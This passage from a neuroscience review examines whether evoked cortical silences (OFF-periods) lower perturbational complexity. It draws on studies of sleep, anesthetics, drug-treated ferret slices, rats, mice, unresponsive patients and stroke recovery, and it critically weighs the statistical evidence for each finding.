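Casali and colleagues compared how fast PCI(*t*) grew during consciousness and unconsciousness, in steps of 25 milliseconds. The growth rates differed most between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the pulse, about when OFF-periods begin in sleeping people. Rosanova and colleagues rounded the curve to two decimal places and took the first moment it reached its maximum as the end of growth, which they compared with the timing of silence in brain-injured patients.

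The curve can level off because of a long block of ones, a return to zeros or a repetition of earlier patterns. These cases look the same on the curve, so interpreting it also requires high-frequency power and PLF. The early part of the curve also depends on later activity, because a large slow wave changes the share of ones in the whole grid and thus $H$. If the wave raised that share from 10% to 50%, $H$ would rise from 0.47 to 1, and the same early patterns would contribute less than half as much to PCI(*t*).

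### Counting state transitions instead

The original method needs dense EEG and takes several minutes of computing time per recording. *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity* (Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues, 2019) introduced PCI<sup>ST</sup>, which takes less than a second to compute and needs neither source estimates nor a grid of ones and zeros. It also works on recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

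PCI<sup>ST</sup> also starts from the averaged response, but separates it into principal components. Each component is a time course that several electrodes share to different degrees. If all the electrodes recorded the same wave at different strengths, one component would describe the whole response. Comolatti and colleagues keep the components that together account for at least 99% of the response's power, then discard any that barely exceed the noise.

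They then count how often each remaining component changes state. They take one moment as a reference and classify every other moment as near or far, depending on whether its voltage differs from the reference by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. A switch from near to far, or back, is a state transition. They average the number of transitions over all reference moments, and do the same for the period before the pulse. The contribution of component $n$ is

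$$\Delta\mathrm{NST}_n=T_R\left[\mathrm{NST}_n^{\mathrm{res}}(\varepsilon_n^*)-k\,\mathrm{NST}_n^{\mathrm{base}}(\varepsilon_n^*)\right],$$

where the two NST terms are the average numbers of transitions in the response and the baseline, $T_R$ is the number of time points in the response, and $\varepsilon_n^*$ is the threshold that makes the difference largest. The code that the researchers published on GitHub sets $k$ to 1.2, so a component contributes only if it has over 20% more transitions after the pulse than before it. PCI<sup>ST</sup> is the sum of all contributions, or equivalently the number of components multiplied by their average contribution. It has no upper limit of 1, so the cutoff of 0.31 does not apply to it.

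In 382 TMS recordings from 108 healthy people, PCI<sup>ST</sup> averaged 48 in wakefulness and 14 in NREM sleep and anesthesia. It separated the conditions about as well as the original index, and the two indices correlated at 0.82. Some of that correlation comes from the large gap between the conscious and unconscious groups, so the indices may agree less closely within a group. The comparison also did not include dreaming.

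Comolatti and colleagues also calculated PCI<sup>ST</sup> for nine patients with electrodes inside the brain, eight of whom had been in the study by Pigorini's group. The index was lower in NREM sleep than in wakefulness at all 42 stimulation sites, by 47% on average. The responses in sleep had fewer components, and those components had fewer transitions.

*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements of both factors in nine rats before and during propofol anesthesia. PCI<sup>ST</sup> fell from 42.4 to 6.6, the number of components from 4.4 to 1.6, and the average number of transitions from 9.4 to 4.1. The response thus became more uniform across the cortex and simpler over time.

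The researchers also calculated PCI<sup>ST</sup> in a 100-millisecond window that they moved along the response. Unlike PCI(*t*), this value can fall again. It was similar in both states just after the pulse, but from 80 milliseconds on it was higher in wakefulness, where it peaked at about 210 milliseconds. High-frequency suppression under propofol also began at about 80 milliseconds, and phase-locking ended after that. This timing fits the silence hypothesis, although the window is too long to show exactly when complexity started to differ.

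An OFF-period lowers PCI<sup>ST</sup> in much the same way as it lowers the original index. If the same wave appears in many places, it adds few components, and a long, smooth deflection has few transitions. Activity that resumes at random phases shrinks to the level of the baseline, so it adds few transitions beyond those present before the pulse.

The two indices can still give different results for a slow wave. Phase-locked fast activity on top of the wave adds transitions to PCI<sup>ST</sup>, while the original grid may contain only a solid block of ones. PCI<sup>ST</sup> should therefore be better at distinguishing a slow wave with silence from one during which neurons keep responding to the pulse. However, a very large wave can hide other parts of the response from PCI<sup>ST</sup>. A component with a tenth of the wave's amplitude has a hundredth of its power, so it may fall within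 the 1% that the method discards. The original index would count the same activity in full wherever it was significant and the wave did not cover it.

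## Changing silence and complexity with drugs

If OFF-periods keep complexity low, a drug that makes the cortex less likely to fall silent should raise complexity, and a drug that promotes silence should lower it. Both predictions broadly hold. Norepinephrine and carbachol raise complexity in slices of ferret cortex, while propofol and several other anesthetics lower it in people and rats. Ketamine fits less well, because in rats an OFF-period follows each pulse under ketamine too, yet complexity falls only by about half.

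### Norepinephrine and carbachol in cortical slices

D'Andola and colleagues adapted PCI to 29 slices of ferret visual cortex and called the measure slice PCI (sPCI). They laid 16 electrodes over an area of about 3 by 0.9 mm and sent 15 brief pulses of current into layer 5, roughly one every 10 seconds. In place of EEG, they used the power of the field potential between 200 and 1,500 Hz, which follows the firing of neurons near each electrode. An entry in the grid was 1 if firing was significantly above or below its level before the pulse. sPCI values are not comparable with PCI values from people, and they have no bearing on consciousness.

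Without drugs, the slices alternated between up-states of 0.3 seconds and silences of 4.8 seconds on average. Each pulse evoked an up-state and then a long silence, after which firing resumed at times unrelated to the pulse. Phase-locking lasted 0.25 seconds, about as long as the evoked up-state, and sPCI stopped growing at about the same time. Electrodes where the silence began later showed longer phase-locking. The P value for this correlation is extremely small, but the analysis overstates the strength of the evidence by treating about 400 electrode sites in 29 slices as independent.

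The researchers then bathed 14 slices in norepinephrine and carbachol, which block potassium currents. Irregular activity at 2–3 Hz replaced the slow oscillation. Phase-locking lasted 0.79 seconds longer than in untreated slices, and sPCI rose from 0.103 to 0.184. After the pulse, sPCI grew quickly for the first half second and more slowly until about 2 seconds.

The drugs shortened the evoked silence but did not abolish it. In an example recording, firing still dropped after the initial response, for less than a quarter of a second. It then rebounded, and further waves of firing followed at similar delays after every pulse. The drugs thus also made the activity after the silence more consistent, and either change could have raised sPCI.

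The slice measurements cover slower activity than the measurements in people. D'Andola and colleagues smoothed the firing with an 80-millisecond moving average, which removes most fluctuations faster than about 12 Hz. Pigorini and colleagues measured phase-locking only above 8 Hz, so they would have missed waves like those in the treated slices, which occurred about 1.5 times per second.

### Higher firing with little gain in complexity

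Norepinephrine and carbachol also make neurons fire more, which could raise complexity regardless of any change in the silence. To test this, D'Andola and colleagues gave another 15 slices kainate, a drug that activates one type of receptor for glutamate, the cortex's main excitatory transmitter. Kainate also replaced the slow oscillation with irregular activity at 2–3 Hz.

| | Untreated | Norepinephrine and carbachol | Kainate |
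|---|---|---|---|
| Slices | 29 | 14 | 15 |
| Firing, relative to untreated up-states | 1 | 1.48 | 2.56 |
| Entropy of spontaneous firing, relative to untreated slices | 1 | 1.39 | 1.71 |
| sPCI | 0.103 | 0.184 | 0.117 |

Entropy here measures how hard it is to predict the next value of the firing rate from the values just before it. Kainate clearly raised entropy more than norepinephrine and carbachol did. It also raised firing more, although that difference was only modestly significant (P = 0.041). Yet sPCI rose by 79% with norepinephrine and carbachol, and by a nonsignificant 14% with kainate.

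Entropy and sPCI can diverge because sPCI counts only what the pulse reliably causes. If 16 groups of neurons fired at random and independently of one another, their spontaneous activity would have high entropy. But if a pulse did not influence them, the average response would be flat and the grid would be empty.

The kainate experiment makes it unlikely that sPCI simply follows the firing rate. Slices that fired more than others under the same treatment did not have a higher sPCI either. But kainate may still have a small effect in visual cortex, because the means (0.103 ± 0.005 and 0.117 ± 0.001, ± standard error) differ by almost three standard errors and the significance level was a strict 1%. In 21 slices from prefrontal, somatosensory and motor cortex, kainate did raise sPCI significantly, though less than norepinephrine and carbachol, so excitability contributes to complexity in at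 least some areas.

Kainate also doubled the duration of phase-locking in visual cortex, from 0.25 to 0.51 seconds. This increase was significant, although D'Andola and colleagues conclude in their discussion that kainate did not affect causality. So the pulse can control the timing of activity for longer without making the response much more complex.

The kainate result complicates the silence hypothesis. The silence after a pulse was brief under kainate too, so if its length alone determined complexity, sPCI should have risen about as much as with norepinephrine and carbachol. D'Andola and colleagues point out that kainate has little effect on potassium channels and conclude that the tendency to fall silent persisted. In their example recordings, however, firing dropped by similar amounts with the two treatments (1.38 units with kainate and 1.15 with norepinephrine and carbachol). The more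 obvious difference was that under kainate, firing resumed promptly but with no consistent relation to the pulse, and no sequence of waves followed. These recordings are single channels from single slices, but they suggest that silence lowers complexity mainly when activity restarts at random times afterwards.

### Blocking inhibition

In *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021) measured sPCI in ferret slices as they raised the dose of GABA receptor blockers step by step. Complexity fell when they blocked fast inhibition through GABA-A receptors, and also when they blocked slow inhibition through GABA-B receptors. One might expect it to rise instead, because GABA can silence neurons.

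Barbero-Castillo and colleagues tested slices with a slow oscillation and slices in a desynchronized state closer to wakefulness. With norepinephrine and carbachol alone, the slices still synchronized at about 2 Hz, so to reach the desynchronized state the researchers also cooled the slices from 34 to 32 °C and lowered the calcium in the fluid. The state D'Andola and colleagues call "awake-like" is thus more synchronized than the name suggests.

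In desynchronized slices, blocking GABA-A receptors gradually restored synchronous activity, and complexity fell as synchrony increased. This fits the silence hypothesis, since interneurons normally limit each burst, so blocking their inhibition should make bursts more intense and cause more adaptation. But greater synchrony also lowers sPCI by itself, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

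Blocking GABA-B receptors lowered complexity, particularly in slices with a slow oscillation. This result is harder to explain by silence. Activating the receptors lengthens down-states, so blocking them should have raised complexity if it depended only on how long neurons stay silent. One possible reason for the fall is that neurons fire for longer without GABA-B inhibition and therefore adapt more. Slow inhibition may also help to make activity differ from place to place.

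Barbero-Castillo and colleagues used a model to explore levels of inhibition that they could not produce in a slice. The model has 2,500 neurons on a square grid, four fifths of them pyramidal cells, and uses most of the ion currents from the model by Compte and colleagues. They weakened each kind of inhibition in steps, by up to 90%, and in other simulations strengthened GABA-A inhibition by up to 90%. Complexity was highest when inhibition was near its normal strength, and fell as inhibition became weaker or stronger.

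Complexity is therefore highest at an intermediate level of inhibition. When inhibition is very weak, the same burst spreads through the whole network, and when it is very strong, activity cannot travel far. A drug that changes inhibition could raise or lower complexity depending on the network's initial state. Anesthetics that strengthen GABA-A inhibition could lower complexity by moving the cortex past this optimum, which would be a second explanation for their effect, whether or not neurons fall completely silent.

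### Anesthesia in people

Midazolam strengthens the effect of GABA on GABA-A receptors. In 2010, Fabio Ferrarelli and colleagues gave it to volunteers until they lost consciousness and compared their responses to TMS with those recorded while they were awake. In the awake volunteers, a pulse evoked activity in several cortical areas for more than 300 milliseconds. Under midazolam, the activity ended sooner and stayed near the coil, much as in deep sleep, so the loss of a long, widespread response does not require sleep.

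Five years later, Simone Sarasso's group compared propofol, xenon and ketamine in 18 volunteers, six for each drug. All three made the volunteers unresponsive, but their effects on the evoked response differed.

| Drug | Response to TMS | Complexity | Reports after waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | Small, local slow wave | Low | No experience |
| Xenon | Large slow wave of similar form across the cortex | Low | No experience |
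| Ketamine | Varied activity similar to that of wakefulness | High | Long, vivid dreams |

The responses under propofol and xenon resemble those that weak and strong pulses evoke in sleeping people, so an OFF-period could explain both. A drug's effect is hard to predict from its chemistry. Ketamine and xenon both block NMDA receptors, another type of glutamate receptor, but only xenon produced a simple response.

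The ketamine result also shows that complexity does not simply follow responsiveness. In their 2021 review, Sarasso and colleagues group ketamine anesthesia with wakefulness and REM sleep as conscious conditions with high brain complexity. However, the volunteers reported their dreams after waking, so the exact time of the dreams is uncertain.

None of these studies recorded spikes, but in 2012 Laura Lewis and colleagues recorded individual cortical neurons in three patients with epilepsy while propofol took effect. A slow oscillation below 1 Hz appeared within seconds of the patients losing consciousness. Neurons then fired during part of each cycle and were silent for the rest. During the active part, their firing could still reach waking levels, and neighboring neurons kept their usual timing relative to one another.

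Distant areas went through this cycle at different times. The review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes the result as a fragmentation of communication in time and space. When one area is active, another may be silent and unable to respond to its signals. Spontaneous silence can therefore interfere with communication even if incoming signals do not cause silence.

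Pigorini and colleagues had doubted that spontaneous silences could end an evoked response in sleep, when most cortical neurons may be active most of the time. This objection is weaker under propofol, which limits firing to part of each cycle. Lewis and colleagues' recordings show that propofol repeatedly silences human neurons, but because they did not stimulate the cortex, the recordings don't show whether such a silence ends an evoked response.

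### Propofol and sevoflurane in rats

Arena and colleagues measured suppression, phase-locking and complexity in the same rats. They implanted a stimulating electrode in the right secondary motor cortex and placed 16 recording electrodes on the membrane covering the rest of the cortex. They analyzed 90 pulses of 50 microamperes per condition, first with the rat awake and then under anesthesia. They adjusted the dose of each of the three drugs until the rat no longer reacted to a tail pinch. In the table, the first number is from wakefulness and the second is from anesthesia.

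| | Propofol | Sevoflurane | Ketamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| PCI<sup>ST</sup>, from 80 to 600 ms | 42.4 → 6.6 | 32.5 → 8.6 | 41.8 → 21.1 |
| Power at 20–40 Hz, from 80 to 180 ms, relative to baseline | +4.1 → −0.8 dB | +4.0 → −1.0 dB | +4.3 → −1.5 dB |
| End of phase-locking | 0.32 → 0.13 s | 0.27 → 0.12 s | 0.32 → 0.23 s |
| Electrodes with a later rise in fast activity | 100% → 33% | 100% → 45% | 100% → 90% |

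Propofol and sevoflurane had almost the same effects. Both strengthen GABA-A inhibition, but sevoflurane also opens a class of potassium channels. Under both drugs, the response followed the sequence that Pigorini and colleagues found in sleeping patients, in which fast activity falls below baseline and then returns without phase-locking.

The drop in fast activity was modest. At −0.8 decibels, power was about 17% below baseline, averaged over all electrodes and the full 100 milliseconds. Arena and colleagues call the OFF-periods "putative" because the electrodes did not record spikes.

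To test whether the anesthetic had merely weakened the effect of the pulse, they also raised the current from 40 to 100 microamperes in five rats. The initial response grew with the current and was about as large under propofol as in wakefulness. Stronger pulses made the suppression under propofol deeper and longer, but had no such effect in wakefulness.

If adaptation causes the suppression, a larger initial response should lead to more of it. But inhibition could produce the same pattern, because a stronger pulse also excites more interneurons, and propofol enhances the effect of the GABA they release. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the response causes its own suppression, but it does not show whether adaptation or inhibition is responsible.

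Under propofol, stronger pulses lengthened the silence, but PCI<sup>ST</sup> after the first 80 milliseconds stayed about the same. It may already have been too low to fall much further. Even so, the experiment does not show that a longer silence lowers complexity more than a short one.

The timing evidence is also mixed. Across the five rats and four currents, phase-locking ended later when the suppression ended later (R² = 0.33). The time at which it ended correlated less strongly with the moment of deepest suppression (R² = 0.21) and not significantly with the start of the suppression, although one would expect the start to matter most if silence cut off the effect of the pulse.

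Arena and colleagues suggest that neurons may stop firing at different times within an OFF-period, or that their analysis blurs the timing. The blur is considerable because, at 10 Hz, the method draws mainly on the signal from about 50 milliseconds before to 50 milliseconds after each moment, while the whole suppression under propofol lasted only about 50 milliseconds. The 20 data points also come from only five animals, so small differences between these correlations mean little.

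### Suppression with recovery under ketamine

Before the pulse, the EEG of rats under ketamine looked much like the waking EEG, with fast, shallow waves. The pulse nevertheless suppressed fast activity after about 80 milliseconds, as it did with the other drugs. On average, the suppression was at least as deep as under propofol. Yet PCI<sup>ST</sup> under ketamine was about 51% of its waking value, compared with 16% under propofol and 26% under sevoflurane.

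Ketamine reduced one of the two factors of PCI<sup>ST</sup>, the average number of transitions, from 9.4 to 5.5, so the activity within each component became simpler over time. The other factor, the number of components, did not fall significantly (from 4.4 to 3.6), so the response still differed between areas.

The greatest difference from propofol came after the suppression. Fast activity increased again at 90% of the electrodes, and in some rats this happened while the response was still phase-locked. On average, phase-locking ended somewhat earlier than in wakefulness, but the difference was not significant. With eight rats, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, and the confidence interval runs from no change to phase-locking ending 0.25 seconds earlier.

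Arena and colleagues also examined whether different areas stayed coordinated. For each pair of electrodes $x$ and $y$, they measured how consistent the difference between the two phases was across the $N$ trials:

$$\mathrm{ISPC}_{xy}(t)=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{i(\varphi_{x,k}(t)-\varphi_{y,k}(t))}\right|.$$

The formula is like the one for the phase-locking factor, but uses the difference between two phases instead of a single phase. The value is 1 if the phase difference between two areas is always the same. The researchers left out phase differences near zero or half a cycle, which can arise when two electrodes pick up the same current. For each electrode, they then calculated the share of other electrodes with which it had become significantly more synchronized after the pulse.

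During the suppression, this share was lower under ketamine (55%) than in wakefulness (75%). Between 180 and 300 milliseconds after the pulse, the difference was no longer significant (59% against 69%). Under propofol, the share was 39% during the suppression and then fell to 16%. A silent period can thus briefly interrupt the coordination between areas without ending it.

Across all conditions, rats with more of these connections after the suppression had higher PCI<sup>ST</sup> (R² = 0.68), though much of this correlation could come from the large differences between the drugs and wakefulness.

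The depth of the stimulating electrode gives another reason to doubt that stronger suppression always lowers complexity. The electrode tips lay about 0.1 to 0.8 mm below the cortical surface. Under ketamine, rats with deeper electrodes showed stronger suppression, but also longer phase-locking and higher PCI<sup>ST</sup>. The comparison includes only six animals, and deeper stimulation may excite different neurons, which could strengthen both the suppression and the later response.

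Complexity under ketamine was similar to that of wakefulness in the volunteers but clearly reduced in the rats. The studies differed in dose, species and method of stimulation. Rats cannot report dreams, so nobody knows whether their intermediate value corresponds to a different kind of experience, to experience in only some of the animals, or to no experience.

The ketamine data suggest a weaker form of the silence hypothesis than the propofol results alone do. Suppression soon after the pulse may help simplify the response, since the number of transitions fell. But when later activity remained widespread and partly phase-locked, this suppression did not reduce complexity to the level seen under propofol and sevoflurane.

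### Silence and rebound in awake mice

Arena and colleagues also found traces of suppression in awake rats. These traces were briefer and shallower than under propofol, weakened with distance from the stimulated site, and did not interrupt phase-locking. The researchers suspect that the pulse briefly recruits inhibitory neurons, citing earlier recordings from awake rats in which probable inhibitory neurons fired more just before the rest of the population fell silent. That silence was longer and more synchronized when the rats had been awake for a long time, so its length depends on the state of the cortex even during wakefulness.

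Leslie Claar, Irene Rembado and colleagues (2023) studied this response in head-fixed mice, using EEG and probes that recorded spikes in the cortex and thalamus. When they stimulated the deep layers of the cortex in awake mice, nearby neurons fired briefly, fell silent for about 120 milliseconds and then fired above their earlier rate. Neurons in the thalamus followed a similar sequence, and part of their rebound consisted of rapid bursts. The rebound coincided with a pronounced late wave in the EEG.

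The thalamus could prolong the response beyond such a silence, because thalamic neurons tend to fire in bursts as they recover from hyperpolarization, and these bursts excite the cortex again. In the awake mice, this rebound came at a consistent enough delay to produce a large wave in the averaged response, so the silence was one stage of a long response. After an OFF-period in sleep, by contrast, fast activity returns at unpredictable times.

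The silence, the rebound and the late EEG wave were all weaker when the mice ran, and all three disappeared under isoflurane, another general anesthetic. The isoflurane result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the silence hypothesis, because the response was shorter even without the silent period that the pulse had evoked in wakefulness. However, a drop in firing is harder to detect when neurons already fire little, as they often do under isoflurane. If the silence was in fact absent, something else must have ended the response, such as weaker transmission between cortex and thalamus.

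Claar and colleagues inferred the role of the thalamus from the timing of its activity and its close relation to the late EEG wave. Preventing the thalamic burst in an awake mouse, without changing the initial cortical response, would test that inference. If the late wave disappeared and complexity fell even though the cortical silence lasted just as long, the failure of activity to return would explain the low complexity better than the silence.

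## Silent periods in the awake injured brain

After a severe brain injury, the cortex can respond to a magnetic pulse as it does in deep sleep, even though the patient is awake. Rosanova and colleagues found that the pulse evoked OFF-periods in all 16 of their patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS). Other researchers have since found OFF-periods in conscious people with strokes and other injuries, but mainly near the damage. Consciousness may therefore depend more on how much of the cortex falls silent than on whether any of it does.

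### Unresponsive patients

Many UWS patients retain large parts of the cortex that are active and react to sights or sounds, but the reaction rarely spreads beyond the first sensory areas. To find out why, Rosanova and colleagues compared the patients with 20 healthy volunteers, eight of whom they also tested in deep NREM sleep. They used MRI scans to aim the coil at undamaged frontal or parietal cortex and recorded the response to at least 200 pulses at each site. They stopped to rouse any patient who seemed drowsy, because ordinary drowsiness might also have caused OFF-periods.

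| | Healthy, awake | Healthy, NREM sleep | UWS, awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Start of high-frequency suppression | No suppression | 127 ms | 103 ms |
| End of phase-locking (parietal stimulation) | 248 ms | 168 ms | 167 ms |
| PCI | 0.32–0.64 | Not reported | 0.13–0.30 |
| PCI stops growing | 272 ms | Not reported | 197 ms |

In the patients, a slow wave with suppressed fast activity followed the pulses at every stimulated site. It appeared whether or not the EEG had contained slow waves just before the pulse.

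The timing fits the silence hypothesis, both on average and across patients. On average, suppression began first, then phase-locking ended, and complexity stopped growing last. Where suppression peaked later, complexity also grew for longer (R² = 0.46), and the duration of phase-locking predicted the end of growth about equally well (R² = 0.56). The researchers treated 24 measurements from 16 patients as independent, which overstates the evidence somewhat, but correlations this strong would be significant even with 16 data points.

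One patient recovered during the study. The researchers tested this patient 48 hours after sedation ended, then in a minimally conscious state, and again once the patient had emerged from that state. Over about two weeks, the suppression weakened, phase-locking lasted longer, and PCI rose to the level seen in conscious people.

### Other explanations for the low complexity

Rosanova and colleagues selected patients with a PCI below 0.31, so the gap between the patients' PCI values and those of the volunteers reflects this selection. All the patients came from the earlier study by Casarotto and colleagues, in which 9 of 43 UWS patients had values above that cutoff. The new results therefore show that OFF-periods are common in UWS patients with low complexity, but not how common they are in UWS generally.

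The selection also left out UWS patients with high PCI, who would have been the most useful comparison. If OFF-periods keep complexity low, they should be rare or confined to a few places in these patients. Healthy volunteers differ from the selected patients in too many other ways to test this, since they have neither brain damage nor a recent stay in intensive care.

Structural damage could also lower complexity directly, because a response cannot spread through destroyed fibers, and an area that has lost most of its connections has few ways to vary its activity. Connections are intact in sleep, but in the patients, lost connections and OFF-periods could both contribute to low complexity.

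The correlations in timing are evidence against damage as the only cause, because lost fibers alone would not obviously make complexity stop growing when neurons fall silent. But a more severe injury could both leave fewer connections to sustain a response and make neurons more likely to fall silent.

The timing also suggests that the response's early end explains only part of the patients' lower PCI. If complexity grew at the same steady rate in both groups, stopping at 197 instead of 272 milliseconds would reduce the number of patterns by about 28%. Yet the midpoint of the patients' PCI range is about 55% below that of the volunteers. A midpoint is only a rough substitute for an average, but the difference is large enough to suggest that complexity also grew more slowly in the patients. Uniform slow waves or missing connections could cause this slower growth.

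The patient who recovered provides better evidence against a purely structural explanation, since two weeks is a short time for extensive new wiring to form. But this is a single case, and several things changed at once. For example, some of the sedative could still have been active during the first test, and sedatives also lower PCI in healthy people. The case shows that OFF-periods and low complexity can disappear together, but not that one caused the other.

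### Conscious people with focal injuries

In *Local sleep-like cortical reactivity in the awake brain after focal injury* (2020), Sarasso, D'Ambrosio and colleagues applied the same method to 30 conscious patients with long-standing brain damage from blocked arteries, bleeding or trauma. Pulses near the damage evoked slow waves and OFF-periods, and the response was locally less complex. Pulses to the opposite hemisphere evoked complex responses typical of wakefulness.

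An OFF-period at one site is therefore compatible with consciousness. The comparison between hemispheres also rules out some whole-brain causes, such as medication or drowsiness, which should have affected both sides. It cannot separate the effect of the silent periods from that of damaged connections, because both are concentrated around the injury.

Another disadvantage of studying accidental injuries is that nobody has recorded the patient's brain beforehand. Russo, Pigorini and colleagues (2021), in *Focal lesions induce large-scale percolation of sleep-like intracerebral activity in awake humans*, avoided this problem by studying 21 patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes inside their brains. To reduce seizures, doctors used heat to destroy small pieces of tissue between neighboring electrode contacts. Each lesion was an ellipsoid with radii of about 3 and 1.5 mm. The patients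 were awake, and the researchers recorded about 12 minutes of spontaneous activity before the procedure and about 12 minutes after it.

Activity between 0.5 and 4 Hz increased most within about 29 mm of the lesions, a distance almost ten times the longer radius of a lesion. It also increased at some contacts up to 60 mm away. Doctors had previously stimulated the same sites with single electrical pulses, so the researchers could test whether these distant effects followed the brain's connections. Within 29 mm, slow activity increased more at contacts that were closer to a lesion and at those that had responded more strongly to the earlier pulses. Farther away, only the earlier response was a significant predictor, and distance and response strength together explained only about 11% of the variation at these farther contacts.

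At about 10% of the contacts, slow activity rose to the level of the patient's own deep sleep. Slow waves at these contacts increased from 7.6 to 13.5 per minute, compared with 23.2 in deep sleep. This increase was expected because the researchers had selected the contacts for their rise in slow activity. Activity above 60 Hz is more informative. It changed during the waves much as it did in sleep, which suggests that neurons were falling silent.

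Epileptic discharges can also look like slow waves. Russo and colleagues removed recordings with such discharges and found that slow activity had not increased more where discharges were frequent. The new waves also had the symmetrical shape of sleep waves, whereas epileptic waves tend to be lopsided.

The lesions destroyed very little tissue, so the changes several centimeters away must be mostly functional. This supports the idea that damage can make intact cortex behave as if asleep. However, Russo and colleagues measured only spontaneous activity after the procedure and did not test whether a pulse would have evoked an OFF-period or a less complex response. Their recordings also cover only the first minutes after an injury.

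### Complexity and silence after a stroke

Stroke patients often improve over weeks or months, so researchers can compare changes in silent periods and complexity. In the preprint *Local Neuronal Sleep after Stroke*, Tscherpel, Mustin and colleagues (2024) studied 40 patients with weakness in one arm or hand. They stimulated the motor cortex of the injured hemisphere within two weeks of the stroke and retested 28 of them at least three months later.

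In the first two weeks, ten patients responded with a slow wave and suppressed fast activity. Their average PCI was 0.31, the cutoff between conscious and unconscious conditions, and seven patients had values below it. All the patients could give informed consent, so low complexity at one damaged site does not mean a person is unconscious.

After three months, the slow waves had disappeared in everyone tested, and all PCI values were above the cutoff. But the suppression of fast activity had hardly changed in the patients who had initially shown slow waves, and phase-locking near the stimulated site did not last significantly longer than before. So complexity had recovered even though two supposed causes of its loss remained.

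This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppression near the coil determines PCI. The slow wave itself may have been lowering PCI by filling the grid of cortical activity with a uniform block. Alternatively, suppression may have persisted at the four electrodes near the coil while more distant areas recovered, which could raise PCI because it includes the whole cortex. The subgroup was also small, so the lack of a significant change does not rule out a real one.

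Sarasso, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, in *The reduction of sleep-like perilesional cortical dynamics underlies clinical recovery in stroke*, followed 12 patients whose strokes had damaged the cortex. At the beginning and end of a rehabilitation stay, on average 86 days apart, they stimulated intact tissue within 2 cm of the damage and the matching site in the other hemisphere. They measured complexity with a version of PCI<sup>ST</sup> restricted to the four electrodes nearest the coil.

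| | Near the injury | Opposite hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the slow wave (first value near the injury = 100) | 100 → 76 | 28 → 31 |
| Power above 20 Hz, relative to baseline | −0.06 → +0.09 dB | +0.34 → +0.29 dB |
| Local PCI<sup>ST</sup> | 11.6 → 14.0 | 18.6 → 17.8 |

In these patients, silent periods diminished and complexity rose near the injury. Patients whose slow waves shrank more also improved more on a standard scale of stroke symptoms (ρ = 0.62), as did those whose local complexity rose more (ρ = −0.68, negative because a lower score means fewer symptoms). The change in high-frequency power was not clearly related to improvement (ρ = −0.18).

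The evidence that complexity recovered specifically near the injury is weaker than it appears in the table. The increase there was barely significant (P = 0.04), and the change over time did not differ significantly between the two hemispheres (P = 0.16). The correlations are also uncertain because there were only 12 patients. In addition, a patient who is recovering well for any reason is likely to improve on several measures.

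The two studies differ on whether suppression persists, possibly because they stimulated different tissue. Tscherpel and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex in every patient, although the lesions overlapped most in deep brain structures, and they used weak pulses, at 80% of motor threshold. In both studies, however, the slow wave followed recovery more closely than the suppression of fast activity did. If that suppression is a reliable sign of an OFF-period, the silence hypothesis predicts the opposite, or at least that both would change together.

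### How lesions silence intact cortex

Injuries can make undamaged cortex fall silent in several ways. An injury can, for example, cut the fibers that bring acetylcholine and norepinephrine from the brainstem and the base of the forebrain. Neurons would then adapt more strongly, as they do in NREM sleep, even if the rest of the brain is awake. Rosanova and colleagues point out that diffuse axonal injury, in which a blow to the head tears fibers throughout the brain, could have this effect on a cortex that is otherwise largely intact.

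Tscherpel and colleagues found some evidence for this mechanism. Patients with and without slow waves had lesions of similar size, but those with slow waves had more damage to fibers of the pedunculopontine nucleus, part of the brainstem system that activates the cortex. Tscherpel and colleagues also cite a fiber-tracking study that found sleep-like responses only at cortical sites that had lost incoming fibers to a deep lesion. Such a lesion could remove other kinds of input too, so the location of the damage does not show which substance the cortex is missing.

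Injuries can also remove the excitation that cortical areas receive from one another. Experiments on isolated slabs of cat cortex suggest that this loss makes neurons easier to silence. It can also shift the balance towards inhibition. According to Rosanova and colleagues, excessive inhibition is known to occur locally after a stroke and may affect all of the remaining cortex after severe injuries at many sites.

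A third mechanism involves the striatum, a structure below the cortex that helps regulate the thalamus. If injury disrupts this regulation, thalamic neurons can become hyperpolarized and switch to firing in bursts, as they do in sleep. In Tscherpel's patients, slow waves were associated with more severe disconnection between the motor areas and the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum.

Gaglioti, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Slow wave generation and propagation in a model of brain lesions*, examined the first two mechanisms in a computer model. Each cortical region contains one group of pyramidal cells and two groups of interneurons, and an adaptation variable $\omega$ follows the region's recent firing:

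$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=k_\omega\left[S\!\left(a_1J\,(y_0-g\omega)\right)-\omega\right].$$

Here, $y_0$ is the membrane potential that the pyramidal cells' output produces, $a_1J$ is the strength of their connection to the excitatory interneurons, and $S$ converts the resulting voltage into a firing rate. Like fatigue in the model of Cattani and colleagues, $\omega$ builds up with firing and then reduces the effect of the input. The constant $k_\omega$ sets how fast $\omega$ changes, and $g$ sets the strength of adaptation.

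An isolated region stayed active when $g$ was below about 9, alternated between activity and silence when $g$ was between 9 and 39, and stayed silent above 39. To study lost excitation, the researchers connected two regions and set $g$ to 11.5. Both regions remained active at a coupling strength of 30. Slow oscillations appeared at 15, and the regions were silent about 35% of the time without any coupling. Losing excitation from a neighbor was therefore enough to produce silent periods, with no change in adaptation.

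However, this result depends on the chosen value of $g$. At 11.5, each region would alternate by itself if excitation from the other region did not prevent it. With $g$ well below 9, a region would have remained active even after losing its neighbor. In this model, disconnection produces slow waves only if the neurons already adapt strongly enough, so lost excitation and adaptation are not fully separate causes.

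The model also shows how silence could spread to distant areas. When Gaglioti and colleagues strengthened adaptation in only one of the two regions, the other began to fall silent too, because it no longer received steady excitation. They then simulated 80 cortical regions, using connections measured in 88 healthy people, and removed each region in turn. The resulting slow waves became less common with distance from the lesion, as in the patients of Russo and colleagues.

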